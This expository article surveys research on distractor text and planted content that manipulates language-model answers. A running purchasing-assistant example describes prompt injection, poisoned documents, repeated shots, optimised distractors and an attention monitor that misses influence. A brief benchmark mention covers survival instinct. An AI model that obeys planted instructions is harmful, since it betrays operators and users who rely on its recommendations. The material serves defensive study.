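# Distractor text in long contexts as a way to manipulate the judgments of language models

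## What a distractor is and how an attacker can supply one

A distractor is text in a language model's input that gives no valid support for the right answer to a question but may still change the model's answer. It can be a stray paragraph about another company or a sentence written to mislead. Researchers were measuring the effect by 2017, at first in small reading-comprehension programs and later in the models behind chatbots. The effect matters in practice because those models now base answers on search results, e-mail, product pages and other text that strangers can write.

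### The systems involved

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model reads a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Its context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the output of tools. The model receives all of this as one sequence, in which the labels that can mark where a document starts or whose turn it is are also tokens. Any part of the context can in principle affect any part of the answer, because the model weights every earlier token when it computes the next one, in a step called attention.

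In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. This gives the model access to facts that are newer than its training or private to a company, but it also lets whoever writes the documents write part of the context. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as opening pages or sending messages, and reads the results as it goes. A misleading page from an early step may therefore still be in the context much later. An AI judge is a model that scores, ranks or classifies other text, and whoever wrote that text often has a stake in the result.

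Suppose a buyer at a factory asks a purchasing assistant which of two valve suppliers, Northgate or Halvorsen, delivers more reliably. A search program fetches twenty documents, and a language model uses them to write a recommendation. This setup is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only two of the documents are relevant, both of them the factory's own delivery records, and they favor Northgate. The assistant also acts as a judge because it ranks the two firms, and it would be an agent if it could place the order.

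### Sorting distractors by content and by origin

The other eighteen documents could hold distractors of several kinds.

| Content | Example among the documents |
|---|---|
| Meaningless | A scanned brochure that came out of the conversion software as broken characters |
| Off-topic | The factory canteen's menu for March |
| On-topic but unhelpful | Halvorsen's punctuality figures for pumps, which the buyer does not want |
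| False | A news page reporting that Northgate lost its export license, which it still holds |
| Commanding | A line on a web page directing any AI system that reads it to recommend Halvorsen |
| Repeated examples | A file of sixty made-up supplier comparisons, all ending with Halvorsen as the choice |

The pump figures are a hard distractor, which is one that looks useful because it is on the same subject as the question. The sixty comparisons work through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from worked examples in its context without any change to its weights. Researchers call each example a shot. The false news page fits the list slightly less well because it is relevant to the question. If a model believes the page, it has kept to the question but trusted a bad source, and a filter that removes irrelevant text would let the page through.

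A distractor may get into the context by accident, or someone may plant it to change the output, and the wording will not always show which. An old memo telling staff to order from Halvorsen during a strike contains a command, but nobody wrote it for the assistant. Halvorsen's pump figures may be accurate and still have been planted, if the firm published them under a title chosen to match buyers' searches. *AgentNoiseBench*, a test of models that use tools, divides the realistic noise that reaches agents into noise from users and noise from tools. Both kinds can arise without an attacker.

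Prompt injection is planted text that gives the model a command. A poisoned document is one that an attacker plants in a document store or on the web so that a search will retrieve it and the model will give a false answer the attacker chose.

A test with randomly chosen distractors estimates how often stray text does harm. It can underestimate the harm from a deliberate attack, because an attacker can write twenty versions of a distractor, try them out and publish the one that works.

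### What an attacker can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the supplier case, Halvorsen certainly controls its own web page. That page can have an effect only if it is selected as one of the twenty documents, and it then competes with nineteen others that Halvorsen cannot edit and may never see.

A form field holds less text but is more certain to reach the model. If the factory asks suppliers to register and the assistant always receives the "company description" box, whatever Halvorsen types there will reach the model without a search having to select it first. The box may hold only a few hundred characters, and the factory decides what text surrounds it.

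An attacker who can save files to a shared document store that the search program covers is in a stronger position, because they can add several files that agree with one another and fill a good part of the twenty places. An attacker who controls the whole conversation is in a stronger position still, because they set the order, length and repetition of nearly everything except the operator's instructions and have space for hundreds of shots. But that attacker is the user, and a buyer who tricks the assistant into a bad recommendation mostly misleads themselves. This kind of access therefore matters mainly when the user wants something the operator has forbidden, or when other people rely on the output.

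Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. Some can only guess how it will respond. Others can query it and see its answers, or even the probabilities it assigns to them.

Some attacks aim to cause any error and others aim to cause a particular one, and the difference depends heavily on how many answers are possible. With two suppliers and a forced choice, any error is the one Halvorsen wants. If the buyer had asked for the best of twenty suppliers, a distractor might confuse the assistant without steering it toward Halvorsen. If the resulting mistakes fell evenly on the nineteen wrong suppliers, only about one in nineteen would favor Halvorsen. A fall in accuracy therefore measures how well an attacker can cause some error, but the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants, may be much lower.

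Security engineers sort harms by the property that an attack damages. Integrity here means that the assistant's answer is the one the legitimate evidence supports, and a recommendation of Halvorsen breaches it. Availability means that the assistant answers in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. A planted document long enough to crowd out the delivery records would damage it. Confidentiality means that private information stays private. An assistant that could send e-mail would breach it by obeying a planted instruction to send Halvorsen the factory's highest acceptable price.

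### Early tests and how later models fare on them

The early experiments all measured integrity and counted any error. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of the paragraph without changing the question or its correct answer. To make the sentence, they changed key words in the question, invented an answer of a similar type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed anything that contradicted the correct answer. For example, a question about an ABC division and domestic television led to a sentence about an NBC division and foreign television.

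The added sentence lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much the words of a system's answer overlap with those of the right one. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attributed most of that drop to ordinary mistakes, since the procedure kept the worst result from up to five variants.

Jia and Liang's variants show how the damage depends on the attacker's access to the system. To reach the figure of 36.4, an attacker must be able to try a few sentences on the system and keep the most damaging one. Adding one approved sentence at random takes no access, and the sixteen systems then averaged about 47, while people scored 89.2. Jia and Liang also ran a search that could query a system thousands of times per question, read its probabilities and assemble ten-word strings of gibberish. The four systems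 tested this way averaged 6.7. When the search could not draw on the question's own words, they averaged 46.1. The gibberish did the most damage, but it required extensive access, and much of its effect came from words taken from the question.

Later systems lose less on this test. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports that ELECTRA-small, a small network, fell from 86 to 71 on the version with one random sentence. There seems to be no published score for a current frontier model. The closest figure for a large language model comes from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which uses questions that require facts from more than one passage. Adding four plausible but misleading paragraphs to the context lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points.

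Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the idea to language models solving arithmetic problems. They chose 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence before the question. By varying the sentence, they produced 58,052 test items, which they named GSM-IC. In one, Maria uses up an $8 bar of soap every two months, and her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. The question is how much Maria spends on soap in a year, and the correct answer is $48. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered $96 with one style of prompt. With another, it answered $960 because it applied the neighbor's ten months to Maria's soap.

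When the prompt had the model write out its steps, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems the model solved under every added sentence in the sample, and found only 6. An attacker free to choose the sentence could therefore have made the model fail on almost all of the 100. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from twenty attempts raised it to 88.1%.

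Scores for current models on GSM-IC are hard to find, but newer tests in the same style give a fair idea of how these models would do. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added different kinds of text to another 100 GSM8K problems. The scores below are percentages, and those for altered problems are weighted toward items whose text changed more.

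| Model | Unaltered | Irrelevant sentences | On-topic padding | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| phi4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

Irrelevant sentences barely affected three of the four models. The exception was gpt-4o-mini, which is better at the unaltered problems than phi4-mini, so general ability does not predict resistance very well. Conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint to text made to look like an administrator's order, hurt the performance of all four. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better in every column.

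Other results also suggest that this weakness has shrunk unevenly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests everyday inferences, such as whether a particular bird flies. The top models generally disregarded irrelevant facts, while two smaller ones scored about 75% on one pattern that included such facts. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models were still significantly sensitive to distractors in synthetic arithmetic problems, and reduced this sensitivity by training on strong distractors. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved performance on noisy problems by 2 to 25% by having models clean up the input before solving it.

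The best-known test of this kind is GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues built at Apple and described in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause that is related to the problem but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

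Every model did worse with the clause than on the same templates without it. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini, from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview. The widely repeated "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points against the original GSM8K. Worked examples that each contained an irrelevant clause did not help. Llama-3-8B's accuracy did not change, and Phi-3's fell slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models match patterns from their training and do not reason formally.

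Later work has questioned that reading. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the part of the study that changes only names and numbers, and found a statistically significant change in just 8 of 20 open models. They did not test the irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the full set, the drop in accuracy was nearly as large as in the original study. On the 117, it was between 0 and 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

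The re-run used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper appeared, so progress in the model cannot explain why its drop vanished. The choice of clauses made the difference. The post concludes that models had sensibly treated the clauses as hints, since people seldom mention a fact for no reason. That is probably right for some items. But GPT-5.5 did the filtering, and it may have favored clauses that models find easy to dismiss. It was also strict, keeping only 12% of the clauses and rejecting, for example, a remark about what an item had cost last month. A second AI auditor kept 36%, though the drop disappeared with that selection too.

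Someone trying to steer the purchasing assistant would care little whether its mistake was reasonable. Halvorsen would therefore have every reason to write clauses like those the audit rejected, which a careful reader might also take into account.

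## Theory and measurements inside models

The experiments described so far compared a model's answers with and without a distractor. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also record the calculations that lead to an answer, or change one of them and see how the answer changes. Much of this work starts from attention, because its arithmetic suggests why a few documents related to the question could harm the answer more than hundreds of unrelated ones.

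### How attention divides its weight

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads that work side by side. The model predicts its next token from the last position in the context. At that position, each head gives every earlier token a score, which depends on how well two lists of numbers match, one computed from the last token and one from the earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

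wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then adds up information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the weights sum to one, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential function turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that scores seven points higher gets about 1,100 times as much.

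*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) illustrates the effect with one correct document among 100 others. Suppose for simplicity that each document has a single score and the correct one scores 9.

| Others at score 8 | Others at score 1 | Weight on the correct document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96.8% |
| 1 | 99 | 71.4% |
| 5 | 95 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 90 | 21.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 2.6% |

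The correct document has the highest score in every row, but ten close competitors cut its weight from about 97% to about 21%. The remaining ninety lower it by only another 19 percentage points.

The same pattern holds for other scores. Let N be the number of distractors, all as long as the correct document, and let p be the share of them that are hard. The margin of a distractor is the correct document's score minus its own. Suppose that all the hard distractors have one margin and all the easy ones have a larger one. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the correct document's term then gives its weight:

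W(p) = 1 / (1 + a(1 − p) + bp + c)

Here a is N × exp(−easy margin), b is N × exp(−hard margin), and c covers the rest of the context, such as the instructions. Because hard distractors have the smaller margin, b is larger than a. The denominator, D, equals 1 + a + c + (b − a)p. The slope of W is −(b − a)/D², which is always negative, so the weight falls as the share of hard distractors grows. The second derivative is 2(b − a)²/D³, which is always positive, so the curve is convex, meaning that it drops steeply at first and then flattens. In the example, a is about 0.03 and b about 37, and the curve is more than a thousand times steeper at the start than at the end. (The effect of repeated worked examples follows a different curve, a power law.)

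### Tests at 128,000 tokens

Gao and colleagues tested whether accuracy follows the same curve by putting one passage containing the answer among shuffled distractors and varying the share of hard distractors while keeping the context length fixed. They used questions from four public sets, with 200 questions per setting. One set, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from more than one passage. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the context was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated words about green grass and blue sky.

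The table shows accuracy in percent at 128,000 tokens with the repeated filler. The last column shows the share of the total drop in accuracy that had already occurred when a tenth of the distractors were hard. This share would be 10% if every hard distractor lowered accuracy equally.

| Model and question set | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Part of the fall in the first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
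| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 96.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 92.0 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | all |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, TriviaQA | 99.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, PopQA | 98.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 67% |

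The early hard distractors caused a disproportionate share of the accuracy loss in every row, although the percentages are rough because each accuracy is based on only 200 questions. The effect was weaker in the larger model, which lost most of its accuracy on TriviaQA and PopQA after the first tenth.

In a context of 128,000 tokens, which holds about a thousand of these passages, "the first tenth" means about a hundred hard distractors. Around ten of them, or 1%, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, but by 10 points on HotpotQA. In a context of 4,000 tokens, which holds about thirty passages, the same model scored 89.0% on Natural Questions with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and 82.5% when all of them were. This is consistent with the formula, because b grows with the number of documents. A purchasing assistant that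 reads twenty documents is closer to the short context, so ordinary on-topic documents would probably lower its accuracy by a few points at most. However, these passages came from a keyword search and nobody wrote them to mislead, and Halvorsen could produce more distracting ones.

On questions that require several facts, random passages can lower accuracy as much as hard distractors, which are on the same subject as the question. On HotpotQA at full length, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 90.0% with the repeated filler, 69.0% with random Wikipedia passages and 69.0 to 69.5% with only hard distractors.

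### Measured margins

The derivation assumes that hard distractors score much closer to the correct passage than easy ones. Gao and colleagues checked this only in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the 1 to 2% of heads whose attention to the correct passage is associated with correct answers. They used 50 questions to find these heads and another 150 to measure the scores. The repeated filler scored 7 to 10 points below the correct passage, and hard distractors scored only 2 to 3 points below.

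The average gap between the two kinds of distractor was 5.83 points, so one hard token takes as much weight as about 340 filler tokens. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they receive about 97% of the weight given to distractors. The gap shrank as the share of hard distractors rose, from 8.0 points at 1% to 4.1 points at 90%, so the first few are even more damaging, relative to the rest, than a formula with fixed margins implies.

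The ratio of 340 applies to a repeated sentence about grass and sky. Gao and colleagues did not measure the margin of random passages, and real irrelevant documents may well take more weight from the correct passage than that sentence does. Weight is also not a measure of accuracy. With about a thousand hard distractors and the measured margins, the formula gives the correct passage only one or two percent of the weight, yet Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of the Natural Questions items correctly. Some of those answers may have come from its training data.

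Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared attention and errors trial by trial. Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to repeat a four-digit code that one sentence in the context assigned to, for example, "the river". Over 126,473 trials, the log of the share of attention on that sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much support the right code lost, while the log of the context's length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right code lost almost no support until the share fell to about 0.35, after which the losses rose steeply. A threshold like this would explain how a model can seem unaffected by several distractors and then fail after a few more.

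Liu's result is less relevant to distractors than these figures suggest, because nearly all the drop in performance came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. Nothing in the context marked one of the codes as correct, so a careful human reader couldn't have told which to choose either. In trials without such a contradiction, performance fell little, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation.

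Average margins can also hide the single distractor that causes the error. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the distractors' scores as independent random draws from a bell curve and assume an upper limit on the correct item's score. If each distractor has a 99.9% chance of scoring too low to do harm, the chance that all of them score too low is about 37% with 1,000 distractors and under 1% with 5,000. To keep accuracy steady, the correct item's lead must grow with the highest distractor score, which rises roughly as √(2 log N) for N distractors. Going from 100 distractors to 10,000 therefore raises the required lead by only about 40%.

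N in this theorem counts only distractors that could plausibly score near the evidence, so adding a thousand clearly irrelevant documents might not increase it. The theorem also assumes that distractor scores arise by chance. An attacker can instead test several versions of a page and insert only the highest-scoring one, which gives the benefit of an extreme draw while adding only one distractor to the context.

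### Two remedies and what they reveal

Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen the attention of Llama-3.1-8B by lowering its temperature to 0.9, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. The temperature is a number that divides every attention score before softmax is applied, and a value below one widens the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.9 would raise the correct document's share of the weight against ten hard distractors from 21% to 23%. Their explanation for the lower accuracy is that the model learned to work with a temperature of one, so changing it after training disrupts the rest of the computation. They did not test whether training with a lower temperature would help.

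Filtering is the more common remedy, but it makes the context shorter as well as cleaner. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues shortened contexts made of hard distractors and random passages from 131,000 tokens to 27,000 in two ways. In one series, they removed only hard distractors, whose share fell from 80% to 3%. In the other, they removed only random passages, so the share of hard distractors rose from 20% to 97%.

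As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, removing hard distractors (misleading passages) raised accuracy by nearly the same amount as removing random passages. Filtering out the hard distractors gave better results only in the last step, when they had almost disappeared. In a further test, the researchers shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy changed with the length but varied little with the share. They conclude that a retrieval system should keep hard distractors out from the start, since removing most of them later recovers little accuracy.

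These filtering results fit the softmax account less well than the accuracy curves do. In the series that lost only random passages, the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. If hard distractors took nearly all the competing weight, removing the random passages should have made little difference. But accuracy rose about as much as in the series that lost some 80,000 tokens of hard text. Either random passages compete much more strongly than the repeated filler, or length itself lowers accuracy.

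Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer input by itself worsens a model's performance. They inserted irrelevant tokens between a problem and the question about it, then masked those tokens so the model could not attend to them. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell 21.1 points from 62.8%.

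Liu reproduced the drop on MMLU with other models but doubts that masking isolates the effect of length. In the task with the codes, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masked tokens still use up position numbers, so they create a long gap of a kind absent from the model's training. On MMLU, however, Liu tested visible filler only up to about 4,000 tokens, so length may still matter for tasks that require more than finding a sentence.

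Fewer, better-chosen documents would help the purchasing assistant under either explanation, as long as the selection keeps the factory's delivery records. Ghaffari and colleagues include that condition in their theorem, where a filter improves the accuracy bound only if the risk of throwing out the evidence is smaller than the gain from having fewer competitors.

### Blocking attention compared with restoring a head's output

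Most of these studies measured attention and accuracy without changing the attention. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, edited the internal calculations of five open models and recorded the effect on the answer. Their basic test puts an irrelevant passage before a prompt that the models can complete from training, such as "The capital of Germany is".

One study tracked the logit of the right answer, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In its running example, the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). The sentences about computers name no other capital, so their effect does not come from the model accepting a wrong answer given in the text.

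Each head adds its output to a running total at the position where it is working, and later layers calculate from that total. Researchers describe a head as reading from the tokens it attends to and writing its output into the total. Kukreja and colleagues made two separate edits to the heads in the middle third of the layers, both at the last position in the prompt:

- They blocked these heads from reading the irrelevant prefix. This raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, while the prefixes had typically lowered it by between 0.4 and 1.9.
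- They left the prefix in place but replaced what the heads wrote with what the same heads had written for the question alone. This recovered 41 to 90% of the lost logit.

The range of 41 to 90% covers four of the five models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short prefixes raised the right answer's logit, so there was no loss to recover, and the replacement had no reliable effect against the long prefixes. The method also needs a second run without the prefix, and it discards helpful context too. When the prefix stated the right answer, the replacement removed 45 to 87% of the benefit in the other four models.

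Kukreja and colleagues then looked for the individual attention heads that cause the harm. They ranked heads by how much attention each one gave to the irrelevant prefix and how much less it then contributed to the right answer. After excluding heads that retrieve useful facts from the context, they chose about ten per model, roughly 1% of the total. Blocking only these heads from attending to the context recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks. The tasks included HotpotQA and GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual prompts and kept the same ones for every task.

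Recovery varied widely around this average. With eight irrelevant paragraphs added to HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four paragraphs, accuracy fell to 44% and masking had no effect. For PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the paper reports a recovery of 63% in its main results but 45% in its appendix. With the lower figure, the average over the four tasks would be about 52%. Masking the top twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful facts, recovered only 31%.

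The mask is limited as a defense because someone must tell the system which part of the context to block. On PubMedQA, one extra abstract raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and masking lowered it to 57%. When Kukreja and colleagues mixed an irrelevant passage with a useful one, a similar mask over the whole context made the right answer less probable in three of the five models. They did not test text written by an attacker.

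### What "attention to misleading tokens" can mean

According to the softmax account, hard distractors do harm by taking attention, yet blocking attention to an irrelevant prefix across a third of the layers barely helped. The two are compatible, partly because the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues asked questions whose answer was in one passage, so every other passage competed with it for attention weight. In the basic test of Kukreja and colleagues, there was no passage of evidence, and the model answered from its training. An irrelevant sentence could still take weight from the words of the question.

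Blocking attention from the last position to the prefix also leaves an indirect route open. The words of the question come after the prefix and attend to it, so the prefix may have changed the information stored at their positions before the middle layers begin. The last position can then pick up that change from the question. Restoring the heads' output undoes the disturbance whether it came directly from the prefix or through the question.

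*Back to the Question* (2026) supports this explanation with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. When irrelevant images had made the model's answers worse, blocking the text tokens from attending to those images in the middle layers effectively repaired the answers.

The success of masking ten heads is also largely consistent with the broader edit's small effect. In four of the five models, most of the heads ranked as most harmful are in the last third of the layers, outside the block where the broader edit had little effect. The two results also use different measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit by less than 0.02 on the factual prompts. The accuracy gains on other tasks may therefore come more from weaker support for wrong answers than from stronger support for the right one.

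The right answer lost support because the harmful heads passed on less information from the question and the rest of the prompt. These heads also promoted words related to the prefix, such as "computers", but what they read from the prefix hardly reduced support for the right answer.

"Attention to misleading tokens" is therefore best used only as the name of a measurement. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models gave distractors much more attention when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, and some attention to a distractor may be part of recognizing and discarding it. Low attention does not prove that a text was harmless either. A monitor that measured attention from the purchasing assistant's last token to Halvorsen's page could miss an influence that had already passed into the model's representation of the buyer's question.

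### Evidence that a model has but does not use

A model's internal state may also mark a sentence as a distractor without preventing it from affecting the answer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept a sentence the same but changed its function in the prompt, using it as an instruction, as evidence or as a distractor. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state could tell these functions apart across differently worded prompts, but this information did not reliably control what the model wrote. The outcome depended on how strongly the relevant text supported the right choice at a few decisive tokens, and adding enough support at those tokens could reverse a wrong choice.

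A model may answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly because it leans toward one of the two words or because it fails to use the evidence. To separate these causes, Sainath, in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, adds a control prompt with the same format, length and distractors but without the content of the evidence. The method subtracts the model's preference on the control from its preference on the real prompt. Suppose a model favors "No" by 2.0 points on the control and by 0.5 points with the evidence present. The evidence has moved it 1.5 points toward "Yes", but the model still answers "No" because its initial lean was larger than that shift.

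Sainath applied such probes to three open models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-2 families, using logic problems buried in irrelevant text. The evidence had almost no influence on the decision in the early layers, and its influence rose sharply only in the late ones. On synthetic problems with several premises, many apparent failures of reasoning came from a badly placed cut-off between "Yes" and "No". Simple corrections to the cut-off raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several rules of inference, in a condition that Sainath calls "oracle", which usually means the model receives exactly the premises it needs. The correction depended on whether the evidence was at the front, middle or end of the context or scattered through it, so no single correction would work for every placement.

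A lean of this kind matters when an AI judge chooses between two suppliers. Planted text that changes the lean can reverse the verdict even if the delivery records influence the model as much as before. Removing false statements about the suppliers would not necessarily prevent this.

These internal measurements all come from open models, many of them small. Gao and colleagues measured margins in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Kukreja and colleagues traced the pathway in models with at most 8 billion parameters and no chat training. Chat training may change which heads matter. When Kukreja and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat-trained version, only 13 of the top 20 harmful heads in the later layers were the same. In the chat-trained version, masking ten heads slightly lowered support for the right answer after a long prefix. Larger commercial models also lose accuracy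 when given irrelevant text, but outside researchers cannot inspect their heads to find out whether the cause is the same.

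## Experiments with irrelevant text that nobody planted

Researchers can still test commercial models from the outside by asking the same questions with and without extra text. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this with text that nobody had chosen to favor a particular answer, such as random documents, old conversations and strings of meaningless letters. Their results suggest how often a purchasing assistant might make mistakes when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

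### Stray text across eleven tests

*Lost in the Noise* introduced the broadest of these experiments, NoisyBench, in January 2026. It combines eleven existing test sets that cover answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment, and customer service with tools. Seven models answered the questions in four conditions: with no added text, with a random document, with a random chatbot conversation, and with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question. Each condition had 2,766 examples after a filter removed those in which the added text might help.

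The paper's headline figure, a fall in performance of "up to 80%", comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3, or 80.6%, with hard distractors. That average is a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. One score near zero can greatly lower it, because the reciprocal of that score is very large. Here the low score came from a retail customer-service task, where the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that task, the harmonic mean of the other ten scores falls by 51%. The plain average of all eleven falls by 45%.

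The table gives plain averages of the published scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

The losses are still large when averaged this way. Hard distractors lowered the seven models' scores by between 21% and 45% of their plain average. But a language model wrote those distractors to fit each question, so they are closer to what Halvorsen might publish than to what a search would turn up by chance. The random documents are more like text that ends up in the context by accident, and they lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by six points.

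Which kind of text lowers scores more also depends on the model. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require facts from several retrieved documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 81.0 with a random document and to 33.0 with a hard distractor. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score fell more with a random document, from 70.0 to 41.0, than with a hard distractor, which lowered it to 63.3.

*Lost in the Noise* also argues that random text alone can make a model misaligned. It cites drops on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. But the paper's table lists those low scores under hard distractors. With a random document the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with a random conversation 84.0 and 85.0. The table does offer some support for the claim, since random conversations lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's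 score on a test about survival instinct from 84.4 to 53.7.

In a further experiment, the models worked as agents with tools such as a search program and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions, but in all three noisy conditions the agents did worse than the same models without tools. The paper's explanation is that an agent treats whatever a tool returns as evidence and carries a wrong idea from one step into the plan for the next. It may also search again based on that idea and collect more irrelevant text. These causes are plausible, but comparing overall scores cannot separate them.

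### Training models to cite the helpful passage

The same researchers tried several remedies on three open models. Prompting and methods that reorganize the context hardly helped. Training on example answers lowered the scores in nearly every setting, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had.

Reinforcement learning worked better. It has the model try many answers and strengthens whatever earns a reward. One version rewarded only correct final answers. The other, Rationale-Aware Reward, also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful passage during its reasoning. An AI judge decided whether the passage was the right one.

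For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard distractors, training with a reward for correct answers raised the plain average from 26.8 to 39.7, and adding a reward for citing raised it to 42.4. Before training, the model scored 48.5 on clean questions, so the full method recovered about 72% of the drop, and the reward for correct answers alone recovered 59%. Some of that recovery is general improvement, since on four of the eleven sets the trained model did better with distractors than the untrained model had done without them.

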